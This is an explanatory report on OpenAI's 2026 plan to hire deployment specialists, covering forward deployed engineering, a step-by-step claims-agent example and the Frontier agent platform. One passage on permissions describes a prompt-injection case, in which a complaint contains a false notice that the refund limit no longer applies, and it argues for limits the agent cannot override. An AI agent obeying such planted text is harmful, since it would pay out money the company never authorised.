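# OpenAI's 2026 hiring of technical ambassadors for enterprise AI deployment

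## What was reported in March 2026

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It develops AI models and sells access to them. Individuals buy access mainly through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI launched in November 2022, while businesses buy it through a wider set of products. By February 2026, more than 9 million paying business users relied on ChatGPT for work, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). The company's latest reported valuation is $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (November 2026).

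On 21 March 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 staff to about 8,000 by the end of the year. The new hires would include specialists in "technical ambassadorship", who help businesses make better use of OpenAI's tools.

### From a model to a working system

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from large amounts of text, images and other data instead of following rules written by a programmer. It responds to questions and instructions. One example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) called state-of-the-art in areas such as software engineering and professional work. Sarah Friar is OpenAI's finance chief, so this is the company's description of its own product.

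A person can use a model by typing into ChatGPT. A company that wants the model inside its own software uses an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets one program use another. For example, an insurer that receives thousands of claim letters a week could have its claims software automatically send the text of each letter to OpenAI's servers through the API and get a summary back.

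An AI agent (OpenAI also uses the phrase "AI coworker") goes further. It is a system built on an AI model that plans and carries out tasks with software tools. The insurer's agent might read the letter, look up the policy, check the dates of cover, draft a reply and open a payment request. The model picks a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then picks the next step. Each step needs a connection to one of the insurer's systems and permission to use it, and a mistake at any step could send money to the wrong person.

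Companies usually begin with a pilot, in which a few users try the system on limited data and people check the results. Production means using the system in the company's daily work. A pilot may go well on forty tidy letters, but in production the system also has to handle handwritten letters, letters in other languages, and old policies in a database that few employees still understand. An auditor will also want to know why the system refused a claim.

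To find out whether a system is ready for that, a company needs an evaluation, a repeatable test of whether the system does a given task well enough. The insurer could take 500 past claims that experienced handlers have decided, run the agent on them, count how often it reaches the right result and set a pass mark. It would repeat the test after every change to the model or its instructions. Few companies have one person who knows both insurance well enough to choose the claims and how models fail well enough to build the test.

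Individuals took to AI with much less preparation. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) described students using ChatGPT when they were stuck on homework and parents using it to plan trips, on a scale nobody at the company had predicted. *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* (Estrada, 2026) reported that, after the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, Friar saw a "mismatch" between what AI can do and the value companies get from it, with most organisations barely using what it offers. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that diagnosis, since customers who use too little could buy more, but it does explain why the company would pay people to close the gap.

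### The Financial Times report

Most details of the March report are available through other outlets' accounts. Palyekar wrote for Reuters the same day that the Financial Times had cited two people with knowledge of the matter. Most of the new staff would go into product development, engineering, research and sales. OpenAI was also "ramping up recruitment" of the technical ambassadorship specialists. Tetley (2026) wrote in the Bloomberg story *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* that the two sources had direct knowledge and that the newspaper had not identified them.

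The technology site TechSpot gave the fullest account of the ambassadors, describing them as specialists placed inside customer organisations to steer the adoption of AI and adapt it to the customer's needs. *OpenAI to grow workforce by nearly 80% in 2026* (2026), from the workplace news site People Matters, similarly described them as people who help clients deploy OpenAI's tools and integrate them with their own. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* instead described the ambassadors as making sure that OpenAI's own teams use its tools fully. That looks like a misreading, as Reuters, TechSpot and People Matters all described the role as helping people outside the company.

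The number of ambassadors OpenAI wanted is unknown. TechSpot wrote that a "significant share" of the 3,500 new hires would go to the role, which could mean a hundred people or a thousand. Reuters mentioned the ambassadors only as an addition to the main groups of recruits. TechSpot attributed the term "technical ambassadorship" to OpenAI insiders and People Matters attributed it to the company, but neither showed that OpenAI uses it as a job title.

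According to the report, OpenAI had also signed a new lease that took its San Francisco offices past 1 million square feet. A Komo directory page, citing the property publication The Real Deal, lists the main buildings, all in Mission Bay: about 486,600 square feet in the former Uber buildings on Third Street, 315,000 in the former Old Navy headquarters and 280,000 in the former Dropbox headquarters. Together they total about 1.08 million square feet.

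Several outlets repeated a hiring rate of about 12 people a day. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Beefs Up Staff to Take on Claude* presented it as part of the plan, while Business Chief presented it as the rate needed to meet the target. The arithmetic fits Business Chief's version, since adding 3,500 people in the 285 days from 21 March to 31 December would take 12.3 a day. The rate was therefore probably calculated from the headcount target and is not separate evidence. It also somewhat understates the recruiting work, because OpenAI would have to add about 17 people each weekday, plus replacements for anyone who left.

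Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) contrasted the plan with a weak American labour market, in which companies were cutting staff or pausing recruitment, often citing AI. The plan followed a change of priorities at OpenAI. Chief executive Sam Altman had reportedly declared a "code red" in December 2025 and paused projects outside the core business. Earlier in March, Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, had told employees to drop "side quests" and focus on productivity, especially for business customers, whom its rival Anthropic was winning in growing numbers.

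### How firm each claim is

The report of the headcount plan relies on two unnamed sources. They may have been executives, investors or advisers, who would each know different things about a hiring budget. Palyekar noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters or Bloomberg. TechSpot labeled its story "Rumor mill". All of the later coverage is based on the one Financial Times article, so it does not independently confirm the plan.

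An OpenAI spokesperson who spoke to the Financial Times for the article criticized its use of card data from the payments company Ramp, which showed first-time business buyers choosing Anthropic three times as often as OpenAI. The spokesperson called it "insane" to work out market share that way, because large clients do not pay for multimillion-dollar contracts by credit card. No account of the article includes a denial of the hiring plan from the same spokesperson. This is weak evidence that the plan is real, because a company willing to dispute one claim so bluntly could easily have rejected the other.

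OpenAI was also taking far more office space than it needed at the time, which suggests that it expected to grow a great deal but doesn't show to what size. If all 4,500 staff had worked in San Francisco, its 1.08 million square feet there would have given each of them about 240 square feet, and 8,000 people would have about 135 each. The actual figures are higher because OpenAI also has offices in other cities.

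OpenAI had the money, according to its own announcement. *Scaling AI for everyone*, published three weeks before the Financial Times article, set out $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia. The announcement also explains why, in March, TechSpot valued the company at about $730 billion and Reuters at $840 billion. Only the higher figure includes the new investment.

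*OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*, published by The Decoder, says that much of the hiring "likely ties back" to Frontier, the platform for building and running AI agents that OpenAI had announced on 5 February. The explanation given is that a platform that reaches so deep into a company's workflows needs development work at the customer's site. The reasoning is sensible and the timing fits, but the link is an inference, and probably The Decoder's own. TechSpot, PYMNTS and People Matters all covered the Financial Times article in some detail without mentioning Frontier, and at least one of them would probably have mentioned it if the newspaper's sources had drawn the connection.

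Unlike the figure of 8,000, the revenue goal has been attributed to a named person. TechSpot and Turner, in *OpenAI Targets 8,000 Staff in Enterprise AI Push*, both wrote in their accounts of the March report that OpenAI expected business customers to bring in about half of its revenue by the end of 2026, up from about 40 per cent. Neither named the person who made the forecast. The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*, which covers a shareholder meeting in August, attributes it to Friar, who had said "earlier this year" that business and consumer revenue would be level by the end of 2026. Without a date for her remark, it is hard to tell whether the Financial Times was repeating a target she had already given or was the first to print it.

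### Progress towards 8,000

Published counts of OpenAI's staff vary too widely to show whether the plan is on course. The most useful series comes from an organisation chart maintained by the technology news site The Information. Palazzolo and Muppidi (2025), in *OpenAI*, put the staff at more than 3,000 on 26 November 2025. Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy (2026), in *OpenAI*, put it at roughly 4,500 on 26 March 2026, the same as the starting point in the Financial Times report. If both entries were current, OpenAI had added up to 1,500 people in 120 days, or as many as 12 or 13 a day. The plan may therefore have required OpenAI only to keep growing at that rate for another nine months.

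The Information's chart, updated on 16 July, still listed OpenAI's headcount as roughly 4,500. The editors probably revised the names on the chart and left the headcount unchanged. If the figure were current, OpenAI would not have grown since March and would need to add about 21 people a day for the rest of the year.

*How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* (2026), from the workforce data company Revelio Labs, gives an estimate of about 10,021 employees in June 2026, which would put OpenAI past its target with half the year to go. The estimate is doubtful because the page lists the organisation under financial services and counts 2,811 employees as early as 2023, close to the total that The Information gave for late 2025. Revelio Labs seems to be either counting a wider group of people or counting inaccurately.

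Job advertisements show only that OpenAI continued to recruit. *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), from FirstIn, a small site that tracks public job boards, listed 749 openings across 33 teams on 21 August. If each opening led to one hire, filling them all at 12 hires a day would take about two months. However, some of the openings were more than two years old, and one advertisement can lead to several hires.

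There appears to be no reliable public count of OpenAI's employees from the autumn. One may come with the company's stock market listing. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that OpenAI filed for the listing in June, but that filing is confidential, and the number of employees would normally appear in the later, public prospectus. Even that number may not be directly comparable with the 8,000 in the March report. In May, OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, a majority-owned business that places engineers with customers. The March report predates the launch, and accounts of it leave unclear whether the new company's employees would count towards the 8,000.

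## What the specialists do inside a customer's business

### Which jobs the phrase could cover

OpenAI does not seem to use "technical ambassador" as a job title. In August 2026 its careers site listed 750 open jobs, none with "ambassador" in the title. OpenAI has used the word when recruiting for other kinds of work. One public-affairs job involved being a visible ambassador for the company and dealing with groups such as unions and educators. An advertisement for a job with student leaders mentioned experience of running ambassador programmes. OpenAI also advertised for a *Community Ambassador Lead*, a communications job that involved building a presence on Reddit and Twitter. That advertisement is probably old, since Twitter became X in 2023.

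The specialists in the Financial Times report therefore probably hold jobs with other names. Matching "technical ambassador" to any of those jobs is an inference from how reporters described the work, and OpenAI could have used the title in March and dropped it by August. OpenAI calls the most hands-on version of the work forward deployed engineering. Its *AI Adoption* news page lists an article dated 22 October 2026 titled "What forward deployed engineering means at OpenAI".

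The ambassadors could plausibly belong to either of two teams. The Forward Deployed Engineering team, with 20 job advertisements on the August list, builds systems with OpenAI's most important customers. The Technical Success team, with about 40, helps a much wider range of customers before and after they buy. TechSpot described the ambassadors as working inside customer organisations, which fits Forward Deployed Engineering better. People Matters' broader description fits both teams.

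The choice affects how large the ambassador plan looks. The first team accounted for under 3 per cent of the open jobs, and the two together for about 8 per cent. TechSpot's claim that a "significant share" of the new hires would be ambassadors fits better if both teams are counted, though job advertisements are only a rough guide to hires.

### Who writes code, trains users and answers for results

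A forward deployed engineer (FDE) is a software engineer who works inside a customer's organisation to build and launch systems on the supplier's technology. The engineer in OpenAI's London advertisement, *Forward Deployed Engineer*, is responsible for technical delivery from first prototype to stable production, and is expected to write code when progress depends on it. *Forward Deployed Software Engineer*, also from OpenAI, describes a job with more programming, in which the engineer codes alongside the customer's technical staff on the customer's infrastructure. Neither job is mainly about selling. In OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer (FDE), Healthcare*, the engineer is responsible for the technical solution but need not be responsible for the commercial relationship.

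A technical deployment lead runs the project these engineers work on. OpenAI's *Technical Deployment Lead, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)* makes the lead accountable for the deployment's success, from agreeing its scope to showing that it was worth the money. The lead also organises how the system is introduced to the customer's staff. According to OpenAI's *Manager, Technical Deployment Leads (TDL), Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)*, leads direct the daily work of forward deployed engineers, researchers and customer engineers, while their manager is responsible for the technical and business results. OpenAI's *Manager, Forward Deployed Engineering* gives the engineers' manager the same responsibility, so at least three people at OpenAI may be accountable for one deployment.

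Solutions engineers work with customers who have not yet bought. In OpenAI's job listing *Solutions Engineer*, for a position in India, they give demonstrations, arrange proofs of concept and answer initial security questions. OpenAI seems to be replacing this title with "Applied AI Architect". *Applied AI Architect, Enterprise* has the new title in its heading but still describes the role as a solutions engineer in its text. In a later version of the job, *Applied AI Architect*, the role has expanded to senior technical owner for a named set of customers.

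OpenAI no longer lists openings for solutions architects, but it still advertises the work under other titles. An old solutions architect advertisement shares whole sentences with a newer one for an AI deployment engineer. Both describe a technical leader who joins after the sale, helps the customer choose uses for AI and guides projects from prototype to production. By August most openings of this kind were for applied AI engineers, so OpenAI may have renamed the job twice. *Applied AI Engineer, Enterprise* describes similar work with large companies' data, security and governance. *Manager, Applied AI Engineering (Enterprise)* lists experience managing solutions architects as relevant and makes the team jointly accountable with the sales team for customers' success.

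The August list included five customer success managers, but all would work with advertisers. The nearest equivalent for business users of AI is the AI success engineer, whom OpenAI described as the main contact after the sale and responsible for "account health", roughly whether the customer is using the products and likely to stay. AI deployment managers do much of the teaching. OpenAI's *AI Deployment Manager* describes structured training and technical instruction, and OpenAI also had them run workshops and programmes to spread use through a company.

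| Role | Writes code | Trains users | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward deployed engineer | Yes, up to and including the live system | Guides people in using what they built | The technical solution |
| Technical deployment lead | Not a listed duty | Organises onboarding | The success of the deployment |
| Solutions engineer, now often applied AI architect | For proofs of concept | Explains products to buyers | The customer's experience before buying |
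| Solutions architect, now probably applied AI engineer | Some, mostly in design and problem-solving | Advises technical teams | The technical success of a group of customers |
| Customer success manager, or AI success engineer for AI products | Little beyond configuration | Runs technical sessions | How far and how fast use grows |

### From Palantir to OpenAI

Palantir, an American company that sells data analysis software to governments and large businesses, created the forward-deployed engineer (FDE) role, according to Rijo's *Forward-deployed engineer* (2026). Palantir called these engineers "Deltas" and had more of them than software engineers until 2016, according to Orosz's *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (2025). Orosz described an FDE as someone who alternates between a customer's team and the supplier's core product team. A consultant who builds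 the same system would normally take the lessons to the next client, whereas an FDE can put them into the product.

In 2025, AI start-ups began recruiting FDEs in large numbers because their customers needed help integrating AI. OpenAI set up its own team that year. Colin Jarvis, its global head of forward deployed engineering, told the newsletter writer Gregor Ojstersek that the team had grown from two people to about 140 by August 2026. *Inside OpenAI's Forward Deployed Engineer Role* (Ojstersek, 2026) places the team between the sales side of the company and the people who work on products and research.

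The team is growing fast but is still small. Even against the March headcount of 4,500, 140 people would be about 3 per cent of the company, far below the proportion at Palantir before 2016. Jarvis intends to keep the team fairly small and focused on learning from customers, while the separate OpenAI Deployment Company takes on more of the customer work.

### The steps of an engagement

OpenAI's healthcare job advertisement lists the stages of the work as technical discovery, architecture, implementation, evaluation, a move into production and handover. Real projects return to earlier stages, and an advertisement describes the job as the employer would like it done. Still, the sequence is clear enough to apply to the insurer that wants an agent to handle claim letters.

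#### Diagnosis

The engineer starts with the people who do the work. At the insurer, the engineer watches claims handlers open letters and look up policies, and collects figures on how many letters arrive, how long each one takes and how often handlers make mistakes. This should produce a description of the problem that both sides accept, and a baseline that the insurer will need to tell later whether the agent has helped.

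Managers often describe a process as the manual sets it out, which may be quite different from what their staff do. *OpenAI forward deployed engineer*, a newsletter article for software engineers, warns in particular that a project can also fail when an impressive prototype solves a problem that nobody at the customer considers strategically important. Jarvis likes to mix engineers who know the customer's industry with some who don't, because the outsiders are more likely to question the way things have always worked.

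#### Choosing a few workflows

A workflow is a series of tasks that leads to a definite result, such as settling a claim for a broken windscreen. The diagnosis usually reveals far more workflows than a small team can take on. Jarvis wants his engineers to pick problems where the benefit of a solution is much greater than the work of building it.

Suppose the insurer gets 3,000 letters a week and a handler spends ten minutes on each. That is 500 hours a week, so an agent that halved the time would free 250. Automating a monthly report that takes an analyst two days would be easier, but it could save only about 16 hours a month.

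The team then writes down the scope of the work and the standard the system has to meet. OpenAI makes deployment leads responsible for turning the customer's goals into measurable outcomes and clear acceptance criteria. The scope needs to be specific, because a team can finish and check "draft replies to windscreen claims under £500", but "automate claims" has no defined end.

#### Connecting data and permissions

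The agent needs to read the policy database and, eventually, write to the payment system. The engineer brings a list of the systems involved, and the insurer's security staff decide which records the agent may read, which actions it may take alone and what it must record for auditors. They might let it request payments of up to £500 and have it refer larger ones to a person. The result is a set of working connections with limits on them. In American healthcare, the limits must also satisfy HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of patients' records.

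If a customer's security staff first hear of the agent a week before launch, they may refuse it access to a system that the design depends on. OpenAI therefore wants leads to deal with such constraints at the start. Data that the agent can access may also be wrong. For example, if an insurer's policy database updates only overnight, the agent could approve a claim on a policy that the policyholder cancelled that morning.

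#### Building evaluations with the customer's experts

The insurer's experienced claims handlers choose past cases for the test, and the engineer builds it. OpenAI expects its healthcare engineers to produce evaluations, rules for human review, procedures for escalating difficult cases, and launch criteria that match the customer's thresholds.

The test has to account for disagreements between experts. If two handlers disagree on one claim in ten, an agent that always matches the first will score only 90 per cent against the second. A pass mark of 95 per cent means little until the insurer has decided which handler is right.

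The size and mix of the test also matter. An agent that gets 475 of 500 claims right scores 95 per cent, but with a sample of that size its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 93 to 97 per cent. If one claim in a hundred is fraudulent, the test will contain only about five frauds, and an agent that paid all five but got everything else right would score 99 per cent. The team would do better to collect a separate set of known frauds with its own pass mark.

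#### Prototype

Once a test is in place, the engineer can build a rough version and test it. The newsletter article *OpenAI forward deployed engineer* recommends asking which prototype would teach the team most for the least engineering effort. For the insurer, that might be an agent that reads only typed letters about windscreens and drafts replies, but cannot make payments.

A list of errors sorted by cause is useful at this stage because each cause needs a different repair. Of 25 wrong answers, for example, 12 might come from poor scans, 8 from an out-of-date policy document and 5 from the model's own reasoning. OpenAI's *AI Deployment Engineer, Enterprise* lists this kind of diagnosis among the job's duties, including reproducing failures and testing explanations for them.

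A prototype can mislead if an engineer has tidied the data by hand to make it run. Managers can also like the demonstration so much that they start using the prototype before anyone has built the security and error handling.

#### Launch

Once the agent passes, it can start on real letters. A cautious insurer would first have handlers approve every draft, then let the agent settle small claims alone if the handlers rarely need to correct it. The handlers need training, and someone has to monitor the results. OpenAI judges its leads by whether customers adopt the system in work that matters to them, and explicitly not by activity or slides.

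A launch can fail if staff ignore the agent. They may also trust it too much and approve its drafts without reading them, so that no one is really checking its work. The letters may change too, for example after a storm brings in thousands of roof claims that the original test never covered. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a guide for developers, presents evaluations as a way to improve a system's performance in production, so testing should continue after launch.

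#### Handover

At the end, the insurer's own engineers take over the code, the tests and the instructions for running them. Jarvis told Ojstersek that FDEs should ideally make themselves obsolete. If a customer needs them again for the same problem, the FDEs have usually not solved it completely.

A handover fails when nobody at the customer has the time or knowledge to maintain the system. Six months later, the insurer might switch to a newer model that is better overall but worse at reading handwriting. If nobody reran the tests, it would learn of the problem from complaints. A successful handover also benefits OpenAI, because it frees a scarce engineer while the customer keeps paying to use the model.

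### Moving old payment software in Japan

Jarvis gave Ojstersek one detailed example, a project under way in Japan in August 2026. The customer has many old applications, and moving one of them to newer technology can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's engineers are using AI to help with the move.

An engineer on the project might spend a day with the payments team, finding out what has to be right for the migration to succeed, and start building tests the next day from what the team said. On another day the engineer might write the migration code or build a screen that shows the migration's progress.

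The interviews matter because old software contains rules that its users depend on and nobody has written down. Many payment systems still run on COBOL, a programming language from 1959, which companies often replace with the newer language Java. For example, an old COBOL program might calculate a 10 per cent charge on ¥1,255, which is exactly ¥125.5. If the program stores whole yen, COBOL drops the fraction and charges ¥125 unless the programmer has told it to round. A Java version that rounds to the nearest yen would charge ¥126.

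Both answers are reasonable arithmetic, but only the payments team can say which one the company's accounts rely on. If it is the lower figure, the engineer writes a test in which the new program receives 1,255 and must return 125. Such tests are especially valuable when a model writes the code, because it can translate programs much faster than people can read the translations.

The example is good evidence of how FDEs spend their days but weaker evidence that the approach works, because the migration had not finished and the account comes from the head of the team doing it.

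### What goes back to the researchers

The Japanese project was also useful to OpenAI's researchers. The engineers noticed that one model kept making simple mistakes in the migration. Jarvis said that in such cases they might report that the model struggles with certain types of COBOL-to-Java task and that researchers need more training examples of that kind, rather than just passing on the customer's problem.

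Researchers can use the report because it is precise. If the engineers wrote only that the migration was going badly, the cause could be missing files, poor instructions or the model. Researchers can improve only the model. Failing examples also let researchers check their work, because they can train the model on similar cases, run the examples again and count the remaining errors.

According to its London advertisement, OpenAI judges engineers partly by whether evaluation results change its plans for products and models. Other lessons become software instead of training data. OpenAI has also advertised for platform engineers, who join FDE groups for a time and turn parts of the groups' custom work into components that other customers can use. If the insurer's engineers built a good connection to a common type of policy database, for instance, the next insurer might get it ready-made.

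Jarvis's team will do whatever a particular customer needs, but its larger aim is to keep improving the model for every customer, including that customer's competitors. An engineer with a few spare days also has some reason to work on the problem that teaches OpenAI the most, which may not be the customer's most expensive one. Customers may still find the arrangement worthwhile because the engineers can report faults directly to the people who train the model.

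### Time on site, experience and pay

Jarvis told Ojstersek that new FDEs at OpenAI should expect to spend about half their time at customers' sites. People in Japan and some in the United Arab Emirates spend about 80 per cent of their time there, while those in Europe and the United States might spend two or three weeks a month with customers. Jarvis would rather have two or three productive days on site than four or five less productive ones. Many customers also have staff in several places, so even an engineer who was always on site would not meet everyone in person.

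In its job advertisements, OpenAI tells applicants in London and San Francisco to expect to travel up to 50 per cent of the time and work in the office three days a week. By comparison, three weeks a month with customers is about 70 per cent of the time. Part of the difference may be that visits to customers in the same city do not count as travel.

OpenAI asks applicants for forward deployed engineer (FDE) jobs in London for at least five years of experience in engineering or technical deployment, including work with customers. It also expects them to have built or deployed systems that use generative models. The American advertisements have similar requirements and also give salaries.

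| Role | Experience | Base pay in the US |
|---|---|---|
| FDE, healthcare | 6 years or more | $185,000–$300,000 |
| Forward deployed software engineer | 7 years or more | $185,000–$325,000 |
| Technical deployment lead | 5 years or more | $198,000–$335,000 |
| Manager of technical deployment leads | 8 years or more | $252,000–$335,000 |

OpenAI offers shares on top of these amounts. The lead who runs a project can earn slightly more than the engineer who writes its code, so OpenAI evidently does not treat coordination as junior work. OpenAI's *Solutions Engineer, Core Enterprise* gives a narrower range, $221,000 to $245,000, for pre-sale work.

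FDE jobs across Silicon Valley pay more than $188,000, Fore reported in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (2026). OpenAI's pay ranges start at about that level and go much higher.

### Demand for the role

Advertisements for FDEs rose by more than 800 per cent in nine months of 2025, according to Indeed data cited by Rijo. The rise was from a low base, since few companies outside Palantir had offered the job until recently, but employers were still competing hard in 2026. In June, Liang's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers* (2026) described AI companies racing to hire FDEs. In Singapore, recruitment consultancies had seen demand climb sharply over two to three years, with engineers going into banks, hospitals, ports and factories, according to Lee's *The hottest new AI job* (2026).

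Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, announced a $1 billion investment in an organisation that will embed thousands of engineers with customers, according to *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*, an August 2026 opinion article in TechRadar. That organisation would be far larger than OpenAI's team of 140, and AWS will be trying to hire many of the same people.

In response, OpenAI's healthcare advertisement does not require applicants to have worked as FDEs or to have clinical qualifications. The company would consider a hands-on consultant, a start-up's technical founder or an engineer from a hospital group, provided they had already taken a complicated system from first conversation to handover.

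## How the Frontier platform works and where it needs people

Frontier, the platform that The Decoder linked to the hiring, is OpenAI's attempt to put all of a company's AI agents on a common foundation. Companies often add agents one at a time, and each needs its own connections and rules. A retailer with separate agents for invoices, IT requests and complaints may have paid three times to connect them to the same customer database, and may have no single list of what each is allowed to do. *Introducing OpenAI Frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) argued that businesses were held back more by how they build and run agents than by the intelligence of the models.

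Fidji Simo told reporters at the launch that she had faced the problem as a customer. When she ran the grocery delivery company Instacart, her teams spent months integrating the AI tools they had chosen, but the tools still didn't work with one another, according to Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises*.

### Which agents it can manage

Frontier can manage a company's own agents as well as those from OpenAI and other vendors. *Management for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a single interface in which administrators build or import agents, connect data and handle billing, whichever models the agents use. An employee can also create an agent by describing a task in a chat box and then connecting the applications it needs, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces Frontier agent management platform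 and new GPT-5.3-Codex model* (2026).

Simo described Frontier as a recognition that OpenAI would not build everything itself. OpenAI recruited six younger AI companies to build for the platform, including Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents. Larger vendors such as Salesforce and Microsoft have less reason to cooperate because, as Goldman pointed out, they sell their own agent platforms and are betting that customers will want agents inside the software that already holds their data. How well Frontier can manage a Salesforce agent therefore depends partly on how much access Salesforce allows.

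Much of Frontier was existing software. TechTarget's *OpenAI Frontier AI agent platform targets enterprises* reported that it would bundle products such as ChatGPT Enterprise with OpenAI's tools for building agents. The only specific technical detail available at launch was support for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Most of what is publicly known about Frontier's layers comes from OpenAI's short, promotional descriptions.

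### One complaint, layer by layer

Later in February, OpenAI's announcement of partnerships with four consulting firms, *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), gave the example of an agent that resolves a customer's issue from start to finish. The agent reads the customer's record, checks the company's policies, files the update and passes the case to a person only when it needs to.

The example has no further detail, so suppose the company sells software by annual subscription. A customer complains that the company charged her £240 for a renewal on 1 March, although she had already cancelled. The company's policy is to give a full refund to anyone who cancels before the renewal date and no refund to anyone who cancels after it.

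#### Business context

The lowest layer connects the agent to the company's information, including data warehouses (large stores of records kept for analysis), ticketing tools, internal applications and the customer relationship management (CRM) system, which holds customer records. OpenAI calls the result a "semantic layer", roughly a shared account of what the company's data mean. It would let every agent treat an "account holder" in the billing system and a "client" in the CRM as the same person, for example.

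In this case the agent finds two possible cancellation dates. The CRM shows that the customer cancelled on 3 March, but the ticketing tool contains an email from her dated 27 February asking to cancel, which the support team didn't act on for four days. She gets £240 if the email counts as the cancellation and nothing if the CRM date applies.

Software can detect the conflict, but the company has to decide which record is authoritative. The finance department may prefer the CRM because its reports depend on it, while the legal department may think a written request is a valid cancellation no matter when someone processes it. Once they agree, an engineer can turn the answer into a rule fairly quickly, but reaching agreement may take much longer, especially if the two departments have unknowingly used different dates for years.

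#### Agent execution

The agent works in the next layer, where it can open files, run code and use other software on the company's own computers, in its cloud systems or on OpenAI's servers. Here it compares the cancellation date with the policy, calculates the refund, sends the payment request and updates the CRM.

A task with several steps can fail halfway through. If a refund goes through but the connection drops before the agent updates the CRM, a second attempt could refund the customer twice. An engineer can prevent that by giving each refund a unique reference number that the payment system will accept only once. The company still has to decide which other actions the agent may repeat, which must be reversible, and who handles a task that stops partway. *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (OpenAI, 2026) describes running multi-step work reliably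 across real systems as the harder part of using agents.

Agents on Frontier also build memories from past work, which raises the less obvious question of which past decisions they should follow. For example, a manager may have once refunded a customer of 12 years who had cancelled a week late. The agent could treat that refund as a precedent or as a one-off favour, and the payment record alone won't show which the manager intended.

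#### Evaluation and optimisation

This layer scores the agents' work and feeds the results back to improve it. *Management for Agents* concluded from OpenAI's promotional pictures that customers can set two kinds of measures. One kind compares an agent's answers with known correct ones, and the other uses a language model to judge a quality such as politeness.

The company has to decide what counts as a good answer. If it measures the share of cases an agent closes without help, an agent that closes 90 out of 100 will beat one that closes 75. But if 20 of the first agent's customers write again the next week with the same complaint, it has resolved only 70. This choice of measure matters more on a platform that optimises agents, because they will get better at whatever the company measures.

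People may also disagree about who gets to define success. CX Today's *OpenAI’s Consulting Play, CX Leaders Might Get Sidelined*, written for people who run customer service, warned that the teams controlling budgets and data often do so. They might settle on a narrow set of operational measures and neglect the customer's experience. In the subscription case, a fast and polite refusal could score well and still lose a customer the company had wrongly charged.

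#### Identity and permissions

Each agent on Frontier has explicit permissions and limits, and its own identity, much as each employee has a login. OpenAI's product page also describes detailed logs of what agents do. An auditor could therefore see that the complaints agent sent the £240, and on whose authority.

Somebody has to decide how much authority an agent has. If it can refund only up to £100 on its own, for example, a larger refund goes to a support manager. The company also needs a rule for agents that act on an employee's behalf. If a trainee can't approve refunds, an agent working for the trainee probably shouldn't either, but an agent with its own identity could easily have wider permissions than the person instructing it.

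Limits matter especially for an agent that reads messages from strangers. A complaint can contain text written to manipulate the model, such as a false notice that the refund limit no longer applies. If the payment system enforces the £100 limit, the agent cannot pay £5,000 however persuasive the message is. It could still pay £100 each to fifty people who copied the same trick, so the company would also want a daily limit.

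#### Interfaces

The top layer is where people interact with the agents, through ChatGPT, OpenAI's web browser Atlas and the business applications that employees already use. The support manager might see the £240 request in any of them.

The company needs to choose one and make someone responsible for watching it. If the request arrives in ChatGPT while the support team works in its ticketing tool, the customer may wait as long as she did for an answer to her first email. The manager also needs to see both cancellation dates because they make the case difficult, even though a request that showed only the £240 would be quicker to deal with.

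Customers' staff have to make nearly all of these decisions, because an OpenAI engineer has no authority to decide, for example, who may approve another company's refunds. The engineer can identify the question before launch, explain how each answer would affect the system, and build what the customer chooses. An experienced employee or an outside consultant could do much of this work, but usually wouldn't know OpenAI's tools as well.

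### The first customers

OpenAI named HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber among the first companies to adopt Frontier. It also said dozens of existing customers, including BBVA, Cisco and T-Mobile, had piloted "Frontier's approach", which could mean an early version of the platform or just earlier projects that worked in a similar way. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* reported that dozens of companies had already adopted Frontier, a stronger claim than OpenAI's.

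Although OpenAI had already listed HP as adopting Frontier, HP spent more than four months evaluating the platform. HP's press release described February as the start of an exploratory period in which it ran pilots and examined the platform's security and its fit with HP's systems. HP announced a wider partnership only in late June, as Gibson (2026) reported in *HP in Frontier partnership with OpenAI*.

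In June, HP planned to use Frontier in customer service, software development and other areas, but it still expected to refine the particular uses as the partnership went on. The two companies also had to make sure that those uses met HP's standards for data integration, governance and security. These decisions are similar to those in the subscription example, even though HP is a large technology company with many engineers.

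In February, OpenAI offered Frontier to a limited set of customers and promised broader availability over the next few months. Business Today (2026) reported the day after the launch that OpenAI had not revealed a price. On 27 February, OpenAI reached an agreement with Amazon to distribute Frontier through Amazon's cloud business, AWS. OpenAI named AWS as the only outside cloud company that would distribute it, in *OpenAI and Amazon announce strategic partnership* (2026). According to VentureBeat, customers could buy Frontier from OpenAI and run it on Microsoft's Azure cloud, or buy it through AWS and run it there.

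### Frontier in late 2026

Frontier still existed under the same name in November 2026. OpenAI described it on its product page as "the platform powering enterprise AI" but listed no price or online sign-up. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a general release, nine months after it promised broader access. It may well have admitted many more customers through its sales teams, since large business contracts are often priced privately and not announced.

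The page also described an Enterprise Frontier Program, which pairs a customer's staff with forward deployed engineers from the OpenAI Deployment Company. So OpenAI was still presenting engineers as part of the offer long after the first customers joined.

#### Overlap with newer products

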